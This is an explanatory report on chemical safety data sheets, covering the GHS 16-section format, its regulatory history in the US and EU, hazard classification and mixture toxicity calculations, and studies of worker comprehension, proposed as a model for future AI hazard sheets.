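# Chemical safety data sheets as a model for AI hazard sheets, and whether workers understand them

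## What a safety data sheet is and how its format was settled

A safety data sheet (SDS) is a document in which the supplier of a hazardous chemical describes what the chemical is, what harm it can do, and how to store, handle and dispose of it. In most of the world, suppliers must give their business customers an SDS with the same 16 headings in the same order. The headings come from the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations text that governments put into force through their own laws. Older documents use the name material safety data sheet (MSDS).

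Artificial intelligence has no counterpart to the chemical safety data sheet. Developers publish descriptions of their AI systems in various forms, but no government requires a document called an "AI hazard sheet". The chemical sheet is a natural model for one because regulators, suppliers and workers have had more than forty years to learn what works and what doesn't.

### Label, sheet and training

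Suppose a supervisor asks a worker to empty a drum that the worker has never seen. The label on its side has a symbol, or pictogram, of a liquid eating into a hand and a piece of metal. It also has the word "Danger" and a fixed phrase called a hazard statement, "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage". Precautionary statements, which are fixed phrases about what to do, appear below that, along with the supplier's name and telephone number.

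That is enough to make the worker stop, but it is little help in choosing a glove material or deciding what to keep away from the drum. For those questions, the worker, or someone responsible for the worker's safety, turns to the data sheet. Neither document shows where the eyewash is, which pump the plant uses for corrosives or whom to call on the night shift, so the employer has to teach those things.

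The split between label and sheet is deliberate. It comes from the US Hazard Communication Standard, a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. OSHA's review of the rule, *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), explains that the agency kept labels short because people are less likely to read a label the more it has on it. OSHA regards the sheet, which holds the rest of the information, as a reference work. Much of its content is technical and aimed largely at physicians, industrial hygienists and safety engineers, though critics dispute this choice of audience. For example, a worker may need to know that a chemical is acutely toxic, while a physician may also want to know the lethal dose.

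Training does more than explain the label and the sheet. Both describe hazard, the capacity of a chemical to cause harm. Risk is the chance and severity of that harm under given conditions of use, which the supplier does not know. A drum may end up in a ventilated hall or in a cellar, for example. According to the current text of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), a sheet describes a product and usually cannot give information specific to one workplace. The employer has to supply that information.

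A plant may also move a chemical from its drum into a pipe, mixing vessel or jug, where a full label will not fit. The GHS lets national authorities accept substitutes such as coloured bands on pipes, batch tickets or a flow chart on the wall, provided they inform workers as effectively as the label would. Workers can use these substitutes only if they have learned to read them, so training matters more once a chemical has left its original container.

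In a labelling manual that predates the US rule, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, then the American industry body, was already referring readers to its own data sheets for complete information. It also warned that labels could not replace educating employees, which it called the employer's direct responsibility.

### The sixteen sections

| Section | What the supplier puts there |
|---|---|
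| 1. Identification | Product name, recommended uses and restrictions, supplier's details, emergency telephone number |
| 2. Hazard(s) identification | Hazard classification, label elements, other hazards such as dust explosion |
| 3. Composition/information on ingredients | Chemical identity; for a mixture, the hazardous ingredients and their concentrations |
| 4. First-aid measures | What to do after inhalation, skin or eye contact, or swallowing; main symptoms |
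| 5. Fire-fighting measures | Suitable and unsuitable extinguishers, dangerous combustion products |
| 6. Accidental release measures | Precautions, containment and cleaning up after a spill |
| 7. Handling and storage | Safe practices, storage conditions, incompatible materials |
| 8. Exposure controls/personal protection | Exposure limits, engineering controls such as ventilation, protective equipment |
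| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Eighteen properties, from colour and odour to pH and flash point |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Possible hazardous reactions, conditions and materials to avoid |
| 11. Toxicological information | Health effects, immediate and delayed, with the data behind them |
| 12. Ecological information | Toxicity in water and on land, persistence, build-up in organisms |
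| 13. Disposal considerations | Safe handling of waste and contaminated packaging |
| 14. Transport information | UN number, shipping name, transport hazard class |
| 15. Regulatory information | Safety, health and environmental rules specific to the product |
| 16. Other information | Notes on the preparation and revision of the sheet |

The order of the sections follows how urgently readers need them. OSHA recounts that the designers of the 16-section layout put what workers and emergency responders want first and moved the technical material back. Someone with acid in the eye needs the first-aid instructions in section 4 within seconds and will never need the numerical measures of toxicity in section 11. The hazard classification is in section 2, nine sections before much of the evidence for it, whereas a toxicologist would begin with the test data and work towards a classification.

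OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, makes the same distinction. Suppliers should write section 4 so that an untrained person can follow it. Sections 9 to 12 are mostly for experts checking whether the classification is plausible, although an employer may find a few items there immediately useful, such as explosion limits. The order does not suit workers perfectly, since the advice on gloves does not come until section 8.

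Where information is missing or irrelevant, the GHS requires the supplier to say so under the relevant heading, and in the EU no subsection may be empty. But the supplier does not have to run tests to fill the gaps, and OSHwiki describes the sheet as a tool for structuring data, not for generating it. In 2004 OSHA noted that it did not require manufacturers to test whether their chemicals pass through glove materials, and that for many chemicals nobody had done so. A sheet can therefore have every section filled in and still lack information a worker needs.

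### How the format arose

Chemical companies wrote safety sheets long before any general law required them. By the 1940s the Manufacturing Chemists' Association had a series covering common industrial chemicals, and in the 1950s Dow Chemical described its own programme in an industrial hygiene journal, according to JRM Lab's *Brief History of the MSDS* (1997), a page from a university physics laboratory. The association's sheets were more like manuals than forms. It produced about 100 of them, the longest running to 46 pages, according to *Material Safety Data Sheets*, a guide on a US school district's website.

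The first federal requirement for safety data sheets, in the late 1960s, covered the maritime industry and included a form. A poster on the history of the sheets (Diebol, 2022) shows three "essentially similar" government forms from 1968 and 1972, so that industry had a common layout early on.

A general duty took much longer to establish. An advisory committee recommended labels, data sheets and training to OSHA in 1975. In January 1981 the agency proposed a rule that would have put extensive hazard information on every container in a workplace, including pipes, but withdrew the proposal four weeks later. It proposed another rule in 1982, received 221 written comments before the hearings and heard 19 days of testimony. OSHA published the final rule, *Hazard Communication* (1983), on 25 November 1983. Chemical makers and importers had two years to start labelling shipments and sending out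 sheets. Employers, at first only those in manufacturing, had another six months to comply.

OSHA chose disclosure largely because it would never have the staff to write its other kind of rule, a detailed standard with an exposure limit, for each chemical. It later estimated that there were some 650,000 hazardous products in more than three million US workplaces. A rule that made suppliers pass on what they knew could cover all of these products at once.

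OSHA acknowledged that its 1983 rule drew mainly on the experience and policy recommendations of those who took part in the proceedings, unlike rules built on scientific studies. The rule did not rest on tests of what workers understood. A secondary aim was to let companies with effective voluntary programmes keep them "without substantial modification". OSHA recalled in 2004 that suppliers already issuing sheets had cared most about not having to change the layout, so the agency specified the information and let each supplier arrange it in any way.

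In 1985 OSHA offered Form 174, a voluntary two-page form with a space for each required item. Sheets were already growing beyond two pages. The 1983 rule required more information on health effects than suppliers had given before, and the threat of lawsuits for failure to warn made sheets longer and more complex. By 2004 most sheets were at least four pages long.

The readership was also growing. A 1986 law made the sheets available to fire departments, emergency planners and the public. The following year, another OSHA rule titled *Hazard Communication* extended the duty from manufacturing to all employers whose workers handle hazardous chemicals. A fire officer might now have to search sheets from twenty suppliers, each with a different layout.

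To remedy this, the industry's trade body, by then renamed the Chemical Manufacturers Association, formed a committee to write guidelines. Employers, workers, health professionals and emergency responders joined the work. They produced Z400.1, a voluntary American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard with 16 sections, standard headings and guidance on reading level. OSHA accepted sheets in this format but did not require it, and not every supplier used it.

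In 1990 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted a recommendation for a 16-section sheet consistent with the ANSI one, and the European Union adopted a similar format. OSHA moved more slowly. It asked for public comment that same year and received about 600 responses, in which a standard format or order was the key issue. Its advisory committee reviewed the matter again in 1995 and 1996. Most witnesses wanted a standard format, but the resulting suggestion was that OSHA endorse the ANSI layout without reopening the rule. *The headache of confusing chemical data sheets* (McClure, 2000) reports that OSHA accepted the findings and put off action until there was a global agreement.

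Work on that agreement was already under way. The 1992 UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro had called for a harmonised system of classification and labelling, including data sheets, by 2000 "if feasible". Trade was part of the motive. The same chemical could count as flammable in one country but not in another, so exporters needed a different label and sheet for each market. The negotiators worked mainly from the systems of the United States, Canada and the European Union and from the UN's transport rules. A UN committee approved the GHS in December 2002.

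OSHA notes that the GHS data sheet has the same headings as ANSI's, except that two are in a different order. These appear to be the headings for ingredients and hazards. The ILO's code of practice, reproduced in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Case Study* (2011), lists ingredients second and hazards third, while the GHS puts hazards second and ingredients third.

OSHA brought its standard into line with the GHS in March 2012 (ISHN, *OSHA Hazard Communication Standard*), and the 16 sections became compulsory for US suppliers. This was more than 28 years after OSHA introduced the general duty to disclose. Letting suppliers choose their own layout in 1983 probably helped OSHA pass the rule after ten years of difficult rulemaking, but it made changing the format later more expensive. In 2004 OSHA was still warning that any change to labels and sheets would be costly and slow and would involve a lot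 of paperwork.

The European Union's early adoption suggests that such a long delay was avoidable. Regulators should therefore settle the headings of an AI hazard sheet when the duty to provide one begins, while few sheets exist and few companies have their own layout to defend. A regulator who insists on this will face opposition that OSHA avoided, which could delay the rule or even defeat it.

### Who writes, passes on, updates and keeps the sheet

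In the United States, the manufacturer or importer evaluates the chemical's hazards and writes the sheet. Distributors send it with a customer's first shipment and with the first shipment after an update, according to *Safety data sheets (SDSs)*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Employers must keep the sheets they receive. Under OSHA's *HCS Final Regulatory text 2012* (2012), they must also make them readily accessible to employees in the work area during each shift, so a plant that runs all night would not comply if it kept its only copies in an office that closes at five. A supplier who learns something significant about a hazard, or about protection against it, has three months to add the information to the sheet.

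The European Union's rules for the sheets are in REACH, its chemicals regulation of 2006. REACH Online's *Article 31* requires the supplier to provide the sheet free of charge, on paper or electronically, no later than the first delivery, and normally in an official language of the country of sale. According to OSHwiki, a supplier who forwards somebody else's sheet is still responsible for its contents, and emailing a link to a general website does not count as delivery. Companies must keep the information they need for their REACH duties, including the sheets, for at least ten years after they last made, supplied or used the chemical. Workers have a right to access the sheets through their employer but cannot demand them from the supplier.

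The two systems differ most over updates. An EU supplier must revise the sheet "without delay" when new information on hazards appears or an authority restricts the chemical. The supplier must then send the new version to everyone who received the chemical in the previous 12 months. In the United States, the supplier sends the updated sheet with the next shipment, so a customer who bought one large drum and never reordered may keep using the old sheet.

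The EU also requires a competent person to prepare the sheet, according to the Irish regulator's checklist, HSA's *Safety Data Sheets for Hazardous Chemicals* (2023). By contrast, OSHA conceded in 2004 that its rule set no qualifications for preparers, and blamed this for part of the unevenness in quality. For some substances, EU suppliers must also attach exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions of safe use and so add some information about risk to a document that is otherwise about hazard.

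### Current deadlines and the latest GHS edition

OSHA last revised its standard on 20 May 2024, when it moved from the third edition of the GHS to the seventh. It set four deadlines, with separate dates for suppliers and employers and more time for mixtures than for single substances. In January 2026, days before the first deadline, OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026) postponed them all by four months. The agency had not finished the guidance that companies needed to comply.

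| Who must comply | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, for substances | 19 January 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| Employers, for substances | 20 July 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Suppliers, for mixtures | 19 July 2027 | 19 November 2027 |
| Employers, for mixtures | 19 January 2028 | 19 May 2028 |

Employers had until 20 November 2026, which has now passed, to update their workplace labels and written hazard communication programme and to train workers on any newly identified hazards. Bergeson (2026) set out these requirements for clients in *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching*.

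Two weeks later, Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026) published figures from SDS Manager, a vendor in the field, which had analysed more than four million current US sheets. Suppliers had not revised 50.7% of them since the new rule took effect. The unrevised sheets are concentrated among mixtures, which suppliers have until November 2027 to update, so the figure does not measure lawbreaking. Workplaces are further behind, with only about one in five of the sheets that employers keep on file dating from after the rule. Since suppliers have revised about half of all current sheets, many revised sheets have probably not yet reached the people who need them.

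The UN revises the GHS every two years, and the eleventh edition appeared on 12 September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists the main changes, which include criteria for chemicals that contribute to global warming, guidance on gases that suffocate by displacing air, and simpler precautionary statements. None of these changes alters the 16 headings. National laws lag behind the UN text. American employers will finish adopting the seventh edition, which dates from 2017, in 2028. Because the headings are fixed, a reader can find the same kind of information in sheets from countries on different editions, even where the criteria behind it differ.

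### The International Chemical Safety Card

International Chemical Safety Cards are often mentioned alongside data sheets. Each card is a short, internationally peer-reviewed summary of a single substance, written in standard phrases for use on the shop floor. The World Health Organization and the ILO publish the cards free of charge. The United Nations reported that by 2025 there were cards for about 1,700 chemicals in 16 languages, and that experts had reviewed some 739 of them against the GHS criteria.

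Companies usually write the data sheets for products they sell, while the cards are written by international experts with no product to sell. Unlike data sheets, the cards have no legal weight, and UNITAR, the UN's training institute, classes them as non-binding. OSHA has recommended the cards to its inspectors as a screening tool for judging suppliers' data sheets. But inspectors can use them this way only for the substances the cards cover, and most products on the market are mixtures, often unique to one manufacturer.

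## How a hazard gets onto the sheet

The phrase "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage" appears on the drum's label and in section 2 of its data sheet. The supplier classified the chemical by comparing data on it with published criteria, which put it in a hazard class (here, skin corrosion) and a category within that class. For most categories, the GHS prescribes a signal word, a pictogram and a coded hazard statement such as this one, and the supplier copies them out.

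### From a lethal dose to a printed phrase

Acute oral toxicity is the easiest class to follow because its criteria are numbers. It covers lethal effects from swallowing a chemical once or over a short time. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals, preferably rats. A lower LD50 means a more toxic chemical. If nobody has measured an LD50, the supplier may derive a figure from other evidence. The GHS calls either figure the acute toxicity estimate (ATE).

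Suppose tests on rats give an LD50 of 200 mg/kg. The supplier looks up this number in the criteria that the United Nations publishes:

| Category | ATE, oral (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | H300 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | H300 |
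| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed | H301 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed | H302 |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed | H303 |

The chemical is in category 3, so its label must have the skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the statement "Toxic if swallowed". The code for that statement is H301, in which H stands for "hazard statement", 3 means a health hazard and 01 is a serial number. The code is only for reference and may not replace the statement.

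Categories 1 and 2 have identical label elements, so a worker can't tell from the label whether a chemical has an LD50 of 4 mg/kg or 40 mg/kg, although section 2 of the sheet states the category. Skin contact and inhalation have their own cut-offs and phrases, so one chemical may be "fatal if inhaled" and only "harmful if swallowed".

A chemical with several hazards could end up with a crowded label, so the GHS has rules of precedence. The skull and crossbones replaces the exclamation mark, and "Danger" replaces "Warning". All hazard statements normally appear, except those that repeat each other. For precautionary statements, the GHS provides a list but lets the supplier or the national authority choose from it.

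Many other classes depend on judgement. For carcinogens, the statement is "May cause cancer" in category 1 and "Suspected of causing cancer" in category 2. These categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not the dose, so the signal word "Warning" means a less severe hazard in one class and a less certain one in another. The supplier has to weigh all the evidence together, and two competent people could reach different answers from the same file. Good human data generally count for more than animal data, but a well-conducted animal study that found cancer still counts when there are no known human cases, and one such study may be enough for a classification.

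For skin corrosion, the drum's hazard, human data and standard animal tests rank highest as evidence, followed by laboratory tests on tissue, other animal data, pH, and finally computer models and comparisons with similar chemicals. Without better evidence, a substance with a pH of 2 or below, or 11.5 or above, counts as corrosive unless something suggests it is too weakly buffered to do damage. A supplier can therefore put the warning "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage" on a sheet without anyone having tested the substance on skin.

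### Calculating the toxicity of a mixture

Most products are mixtures. If somebody has tested the whole mixture for acute toxicity, the supplier uses that result. If not, the supplier may be able to borrow one from a closely related product, such as an earlier batch or a more concentrated version. Failing that, the supplier calculates an estimate from the ingredients:

100 / ATEmix = C1/ATE1 + C2/ATE2 + …

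Here C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture and ATE is its acute toxicity estimate. The formula treats each ingredient as contributing a fraction of a toxic dose, and ATEmix is the dose of the whole product at which those fractions add up to one. The calculation leaves out ingredients presumed not to be acutely toxic, such as water and sugar, and generally those that make up less than 1% of the mixture.

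Suppose a cleaning product is 10% an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is water. The right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1, so ATEmix is 100/0.1, or 1,000 mg/kg. That puts the product in category 4, with the signal word "Warning" and the statement "Harmful if swallowed". The ingredient alone is in category 3. If the supplier raised its concentration to 34%, ATEmix would fall to 294 mg/kg and the product would move to category 3, with "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed". Below 5%, the product would be in the range of category 5.

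The 100 mg/kg in this example may be a stand-in value rather than a test result. A company that buys its ingredients may know only their hazard categories, in which case the GHS provides values of 0.5, 5, 100, 500 and 2,500 mg/kg for oral categories 1 to 5. These values are deliberately cautious, so vague information from one supplier can lead to a stronger warning from the next. If the ingredient's true ATE were 250 mg/kg, the cleaning product would have an ATE of 2,500 mg/kg, which is outside category 4. A supplier who knew only that the ingredient was in category 3 would calculate 1,000 mg/kg for the product and print "Harmful if swallowed".

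Some ingredients have no usable data. Suppose 25% of a product has an ATE of 100 mg/kg, 40% is untested and 35% is water. Treating the untested part as harmless would give an ATEmix of 400 mg/kg, which is category 4. But when the unknown share is above 10%, the supplier must replace the 100 in the formula with the percentage that is known, here 60. ATEmix then falls to 240 mg/kg, which is category 3. This amounts to guessing that the untested part is as toxic as the rest of the mixture, which is safer than assuming it is harmless. An unknown share of 10% or less is treated as harmless in the calculation. The supplier must also state what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity, on the label, the sheet or both, as the national authority decides.

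The formula assumes that ingredients neither strengthen nor weaken each other's effects. Suppliers must take into account any information that ingredients strengthen each other's effects. They may choose a milder category because ingredients weaken each other's effects only if the data are good enough.

Reliable tests of whole mixtures are rare for cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction, so the supplier generally classifies a mixture as hazardous if a hazardous ingredient reaches a set concentration. Regulators also worry about warning too much. Under a 2024 amendment to EU law, certain mixtures whose hazard comes solely from an impurity, additive or similar constituent must be classified only above a concentration limit.

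### Hazard, not risk

The GHS relates hazard and risk as "hazard × exposure = risk" and classifies only the hazard. A cleaning product that is "Harmful if swallowed" carries that warning whether a workplace keeps a small bottle or a full tank, so a supplier can classify the product once for every customer.

A chemical's intended use affects which hazards people are told about. International transport rules cover only the more severe categories of acute toxicity, so a cleaning product can need a toxicity warning in a workplace but not on a lorry. National authorities may also base consumer labels on the likelihood of injury, and these labels may leave out some long-term effects.

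Under the 2024 US rule, suppliers classifying a chemical must now include hazards from chemical reactions in its "known or reasonably anticipated uses". These hazards go in section 2 of the sheet but need not appear on the label. OSHA explains the limits in its 2026 instructions to inspectors, reproduced in the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Adoption of the OSHA's Inspection Procedures For The Hazard Communication Standard* (2026). A supplier whose chemical has a very wide range of uses cannot be expected to foresee every combination, or a reaction inside a customer's secret process. Similarly, a general-purpose AI system may have more uses than its developer can list.

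### Missing data and self-classification

The GHS relies on existing data, so a sheet may lack a hazard statement because tests found no hazard or because nobody did the tests. A reader has to check the toxicological information in section 11 to find out which.

Other laws can fill some of these gaps. Pesticide rules, for example, often require tests. The EU's REACH regulation has a similar requirement for chemicals in general, under an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties before selling it. The larger the tonnage, the more data the company must supply. But registration covers substances and not the mixtures made from them, so even in the EU many mixtures are still classified by calculation.

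The GHS is also designed to let suppliers classify their own products as far as possible. According to its instructions, OSHA does not classify chemicals or approve suppliers' classifications. A company that makes a mixture may rely on the sheets for its ingredients unless it knows or should know that they are wrong. Employers may rely on the supplier's classification, or do their own and take responsibility for it.

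Inspectors mainly check the resulting labels and sheets. If they doubt the science, they can collect the supplier's studies and reasoning and refer them to specialists. In one example from the instructions, a supplier counts five studies that found no reproductive harm and leaves out one that found harm. OSHA would normally cite that supplier for failing to consider the full range of evidence.

Self-classification is probably the only workable approach for hundreds of thousands of products, many with formulas known only to their makers. But it leaves the decision to the party that gains most from a milder label. Public criteria make its decision easier to challenge, but someone still has to check it, and audits of finished sheets have found many errors.

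### What a supplier may keep secret

Section 3 of the sheet lists a mixture's hazardous ingredients and their percentages, which a competitor may want to know. The GHS lets countries protect only the names of substances and their concentrations as confidential. The sheet must still give the hazards, precautions and first-aid measures.

In the United States, OSHA (2017) explained in a letter that an "exact percentage" normally means a single number, although a supplier may give a range if the composition varies between batches. OSHA also rejected listing an ingredient that is present as 0%, since readers might think it was absent.

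A supplier who wants to keep a percentage secret could previously leave it out altogether. Under the 2024 rule the supplier must give a range from a fixed list, which the United States took from Canada, according to Chemical Processing's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*. There are 13 ranges, and they overlap:

- 0.1–1%, 0.5–1.5%, 1–5%, 3–7%, 5–10%, 7–13% and 10–30%
- 15–40%, 30–60%, 45–70%, 60–80%, 65–85% and 80–100%

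The supplier must use the narrowest range that fits. Suppose a product contains 35% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is water. The sheet may give the concentration as 15–40%. A customer repeating the calculation from that range would get 250 to 667 mg/kg, which spans categories 3 and 4. But the supplier has to classify the product from the true figure, which gives 286 mg/kg, and print "Toxic if swallowed". The customer can't check the calculation but still gets the right warning if the supplier did the calculation correctly.

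Ingredients below 0.1% have no prescribed concentration range. If such an ingredient contributes to the product's classification as a health hazard, the supplier must disclose its concentration but may keep its name secret.

J. J. Keller's *What is the procedure for getting permission to NOT list hazardous ingredients* (2025) sets out the conditions for withholding an ingredient's name or percentage. The supplier must still disclose the ingredient's properties and effects, and must state that information is being withheld, using the words "trade secret," as OSHA requires. The sheet must also list any workplace exposure limit for the ingredient, even if it omits the name.

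Some people can obtain the secret itself. In an emergency, the treating doctor or other clinician decides whether the information is needed, and the manufacturer must disclose it immediately, without waiting for a confidentiality agreement. Health professionals, exposed employees and their representatives can request it in writing when there is no emergency, and can go to OSHA if the supplier refuses. OSHA's inspectors can also demand the information.

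Many US sheets may not have these ranges yet. The ranges matter mainly for mixtures, and sheets for mixtures can still follow the 2012 version of the rule until November 2027.

### What the uniform wording depends on

Countries can choose which parts of the GHS to adopt. They may leave out a hazard class or its mildest categories, so a country that adopts category 3 for acute toxicity should also adopt categories 1 and 2, which are more severe. The United Nations asks countries not to move the cut-offs between categories, so that "toxic if swallowed" means the same range of doses wherever the phrase is used.

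UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024) repeats a 2019 UN finding that the GHS was not operating in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries or economies in transition. Governments agreed in 2023 to aim for worldwide adoption by 2030.

The 16 headings tell readers where to find the hazards, but "toxic" means the same thing on different suppliers' sheets only because the suppliers use a shared classification system. A regulator could set fixed headings for an AI hazard sheet fairly quickly, but standard hazard statements would first need agreed criteria, if AI hazards can be classified this way.

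## Tests of workers reading data sheets

Classification rules determine which warnings go on a sheet but do not ensure that workers understand them. Researchers have checked workers' understanding with comprehension tests, which score answers against the sheet's contents. Workers can usually consult the sheet while they answer.

### How much workers understand

Four studies tested sheets that predate the GHS. OSHA commissioned the best-known one, which Kolp and colleagues published in 1993. The Printing Industries of America, a trade association, sent OSHA its own results in 1990. *The efficacy of material safety data sheets and worker acceptability* (Phillips, 1997), a doctoral thesis that later became a journal article, tested workers at a large US national laboratory. *An international assessment of the comprehensibility of material safety data sheets (MSDSs)* (Conklin, 2003) tested employees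 of a multinational petrochemical company.

| Study | Readers | Share understood |
|---|---|---|
| Printing Industries of America | 75 printing employees | 66.2%, among those with at least 15 years of schooling |
| Kolp and colleagues | 91 unionised factory workers in Maryland, four sheets each | About two thirds |
| Phillips | 160 unionised workers from 18 crafts, 120 of them given a sheet | About two thirds |
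| Conklin | 117 workers, 39 each in the United States, Canada and Britain | About two thirds |

Accounts of the Kolp result vary a little. OSHA put it at about two thirds in 2004. A 1997 review for OSHA by Barbara Sattler and colleagues at the University of Maryland put it at about 60%. *Comprehension of hazard communication* (Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues, 2013) gives a range of 64 to 71% for Kolp and Phillips together.

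These scores probably overstate how well workers understand the sheets. Kolp's volunteers knew that the study would test their reading, so people who read poorly or spoke English as a second language had good reason not to volunteer. Phillips's workers were literate native speakers of English, and 95% of them had received training on data sheets. The printers averaged nearly 14 years of schooling. Sattler and colleagues called both the Kolp and Phillips results best-case scenarios, and noted that about 22% of American adults were functionally illiterate at the time.

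More schooling may not help much. Conklin found that education, age and experience made no significant difference. The score that OSHA and Sattler quote from the printing study isn't further evidence of this, although the study is sometimes read that way, because the score is for the best-educated employees only. It shows that educated readers miss a lot, but it doesn't show how much more the others missed.

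### What workers miss

Kolp's questions covered how a substance gets into the body, what kind of health hazard it presents, how to protect oneself and where to find help. According to OSHA, workers did best on straightforward procedures, such as giving first aid, dealing with a fire or putting on protective equipment. They also did well on how chemicals enter the body. They had more trouble with target organs, the parts of the body that a chemical damages, especially when the wording was technical. Many could not tell acute effects, which appear soon after exposure, from chronic ones, which develop over a long time. In Conklin's study, workers understood less than half of the health information.

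A worker can follow an instruction without understanding the reason for it. Someone who reads "wear a respirator" but doesn't realise that the harm takes years to appear may stop wearing the respirator after a few weeks without symptoms.

OSHA responds to complaints about difficult sheets by saying that much of their content is for specialists. That would explain low scores on topics such as vapour pressure, but not Kolp's results, because his questions were about things that workers themselves need to know. OSHA also points out that the sheet is only one part of a system that includes labels and training. But nearly all of Phillips's workers had been trained on the sheets, and they still missed about a third of the content.

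Cohen and colleagues suggested two further reasons in a 1989 paper, which Sattler and colleagues summarise. Sheets describe dangerous conditions and symptoms in general terms, so workers may not connect them with their own use of the chemical. The technical passages may also put readers off the parts they could have understood.

Workers' own opinions of the sheets are a poor guide to how well they understand them. In Phillips's study, 39% of workers called the sheets difficult to understand and a third found the format confusing, yet Phillips concluded that the workers understood the sheets and accepted them as viable documents. Conklin's participants had just missed a third of the content, but they considered the sheets good enough to protect them, regardless of what they thought of the readability and layout. A developer who asks users whether an AI hazard sheet is clear could get similarly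 reassuring answers.

### Cards, forms and the 16-section layout

Kolp's team also gave 18 of the workers one of the short International Chemical Safety Cards. Their average score on the card was 6 to 23% higher than the average scores on the four data sheets. This is weak evidence for shorter documents, because the group was small and the card's slightly easier wording, rather than its layout, may explain the higher scores. Boelhouwer and colleagues add that, at OSHA's request, Kolp's team reported no significance tests on the comparison.

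Phillips made a fairer comparison by writing up one chemical in three formats at the same reading level: the safety card, a form of the type OSHA had offered in 1985, and the 16-section layout of the American standard, ANSI Z400.1. All 160 workers first answered ten questions without a sheet. Phillips then assigned them at random to four groups of 40 and asked the questions again. Three groups had a sheet, each in a different format, and the fourth had none. He included the fourth group to measure how much, if at all, workers improved just from having seen the questions before.

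All three formats improved the scores. The card came first, the OSHA-type form second and the 16-section layout last, but the overall differences were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real difference, so Phillips's result does not show that the formats work equally well. If the standard deviation of workers' improvements were two questions out of ten, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 would be 2 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.45 of a question. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.25 questions, or 12.5 percentage points, and would often miss smaller gaps.

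Individual questions did produce significant differences, which Sattler and colleagues list:

- The card beat the OSHA-type form on immediate and chronic health effects, the kind of content that gave Kolp's workers the most trouble.
- The card and the OSHA-type form both beat the 16-section layout on fire.
- The OSHA-type form did best on spills.
- The 16-section layout was not significantly better on any question.

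The result on fire raises doubts about the 16-section layout, because its designers put the sections for workers and emergency responders, including the one on fire-fighting, at the front.

Phillips recommended caution about adopting the ANSI layout widely until researchers had tested it further. When OSHA summarised his study in 2004, it repeated the findings that workers missed a third of the content and that 39% found the sheets difficult, but it left out the ranking of the formats. By then the GHS had adopted the ANSI headings.

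Conklin also found that workers' scores did not differ significantly by whether a sheet followed American, Canadian or European requirements, although they did differ significantly between workers from the three countries.

If cards work better for workers, suppliers could provide two documents, one for workers and one for specialists. OSHA rejected this idea in 2004, arguing that the label already gives a simple summary, that training explains the rest, and that a second sheet would double the paperwork for every chemical. OSHA also thought it was unrealistic to expect one sheet to hold everything its various readers need and be clear to all of them. The extra paperwork is a serious objection when there are hundreds of thousands of products. The other arguments depend on labels and training making up for what workers miss in the sheet, and none of these four studies tested whether they do.

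A standard layout such as the 16-section one should help most when someone has to use sheets from many suppliers, but the studies could not detect this possible benefit. Phillips gave each worker a single sheet. Measuring the benefit would require timing one group with a stack of sheets in the same layout and another with a stack in mixed layouts, which none of these studies did.

On this evidence, the 16-section layout did not make individual sheets easier for workers to understand, and it may have made some parts harder. The case for the layout therefore depends on the value of giving all sheets the same format.

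### What an open-book score measures

In an open-book test, the researcher gives the worker the right sheet, a question that the sheet answers and time to look. The score measures whether someone with the sheet and a specific question can find and interpret the relevant passage.

Before looking up a fact at work, a worker has to suspect that the chemical is worth checking, get hold of the sheet and think of the right question. The worker then has to remember the answer and act on it, even when the job is running late. Suppose half of the workers who need a fact open the sheet, and they understand two thirds of what they look up. Workers would then understand only a third of the facts they need, and they might still forget or ignore some of those.

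The scores could also understate how well workers understand data sheets on the job. A worker taking a test can't ask a colleague or supervisor what "sensitisation" means, and at work that may be the quickest way to find out.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on the form of the questions. A reader who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 67% on average on yes-or-no questions, but about 33% on open-ended ones.

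### Tests since the GHS

Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues used a more realistic task in *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools* (2010). They interviewed 150 people at 25 companies in Malaysia, which was then preparing to adopt the GHS. Each participant received a label for an invented product and three data sheets, only one of which matched the label. Participants had to give information on health hazards, physical hazards, spills, protective clothing and storage, so someone who picked the wrong sheet could understand it fully and still give dangerous answers.

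The interviews took about 90 minutes each, and every question was open-ended because poorly chosen options can distort the results of a multiple-choice test. Ta and colleagues concluded that people need training and education to use the sheets competently. Their participants were better placed to understand the sheets than many workforces, since only 37% were ordinary workers, the rest were managers and supervisors, and 41% had a tertiary degree. Even so, about a third had not heard of the national regulations on chemical labelling, which had been in force since 1997.

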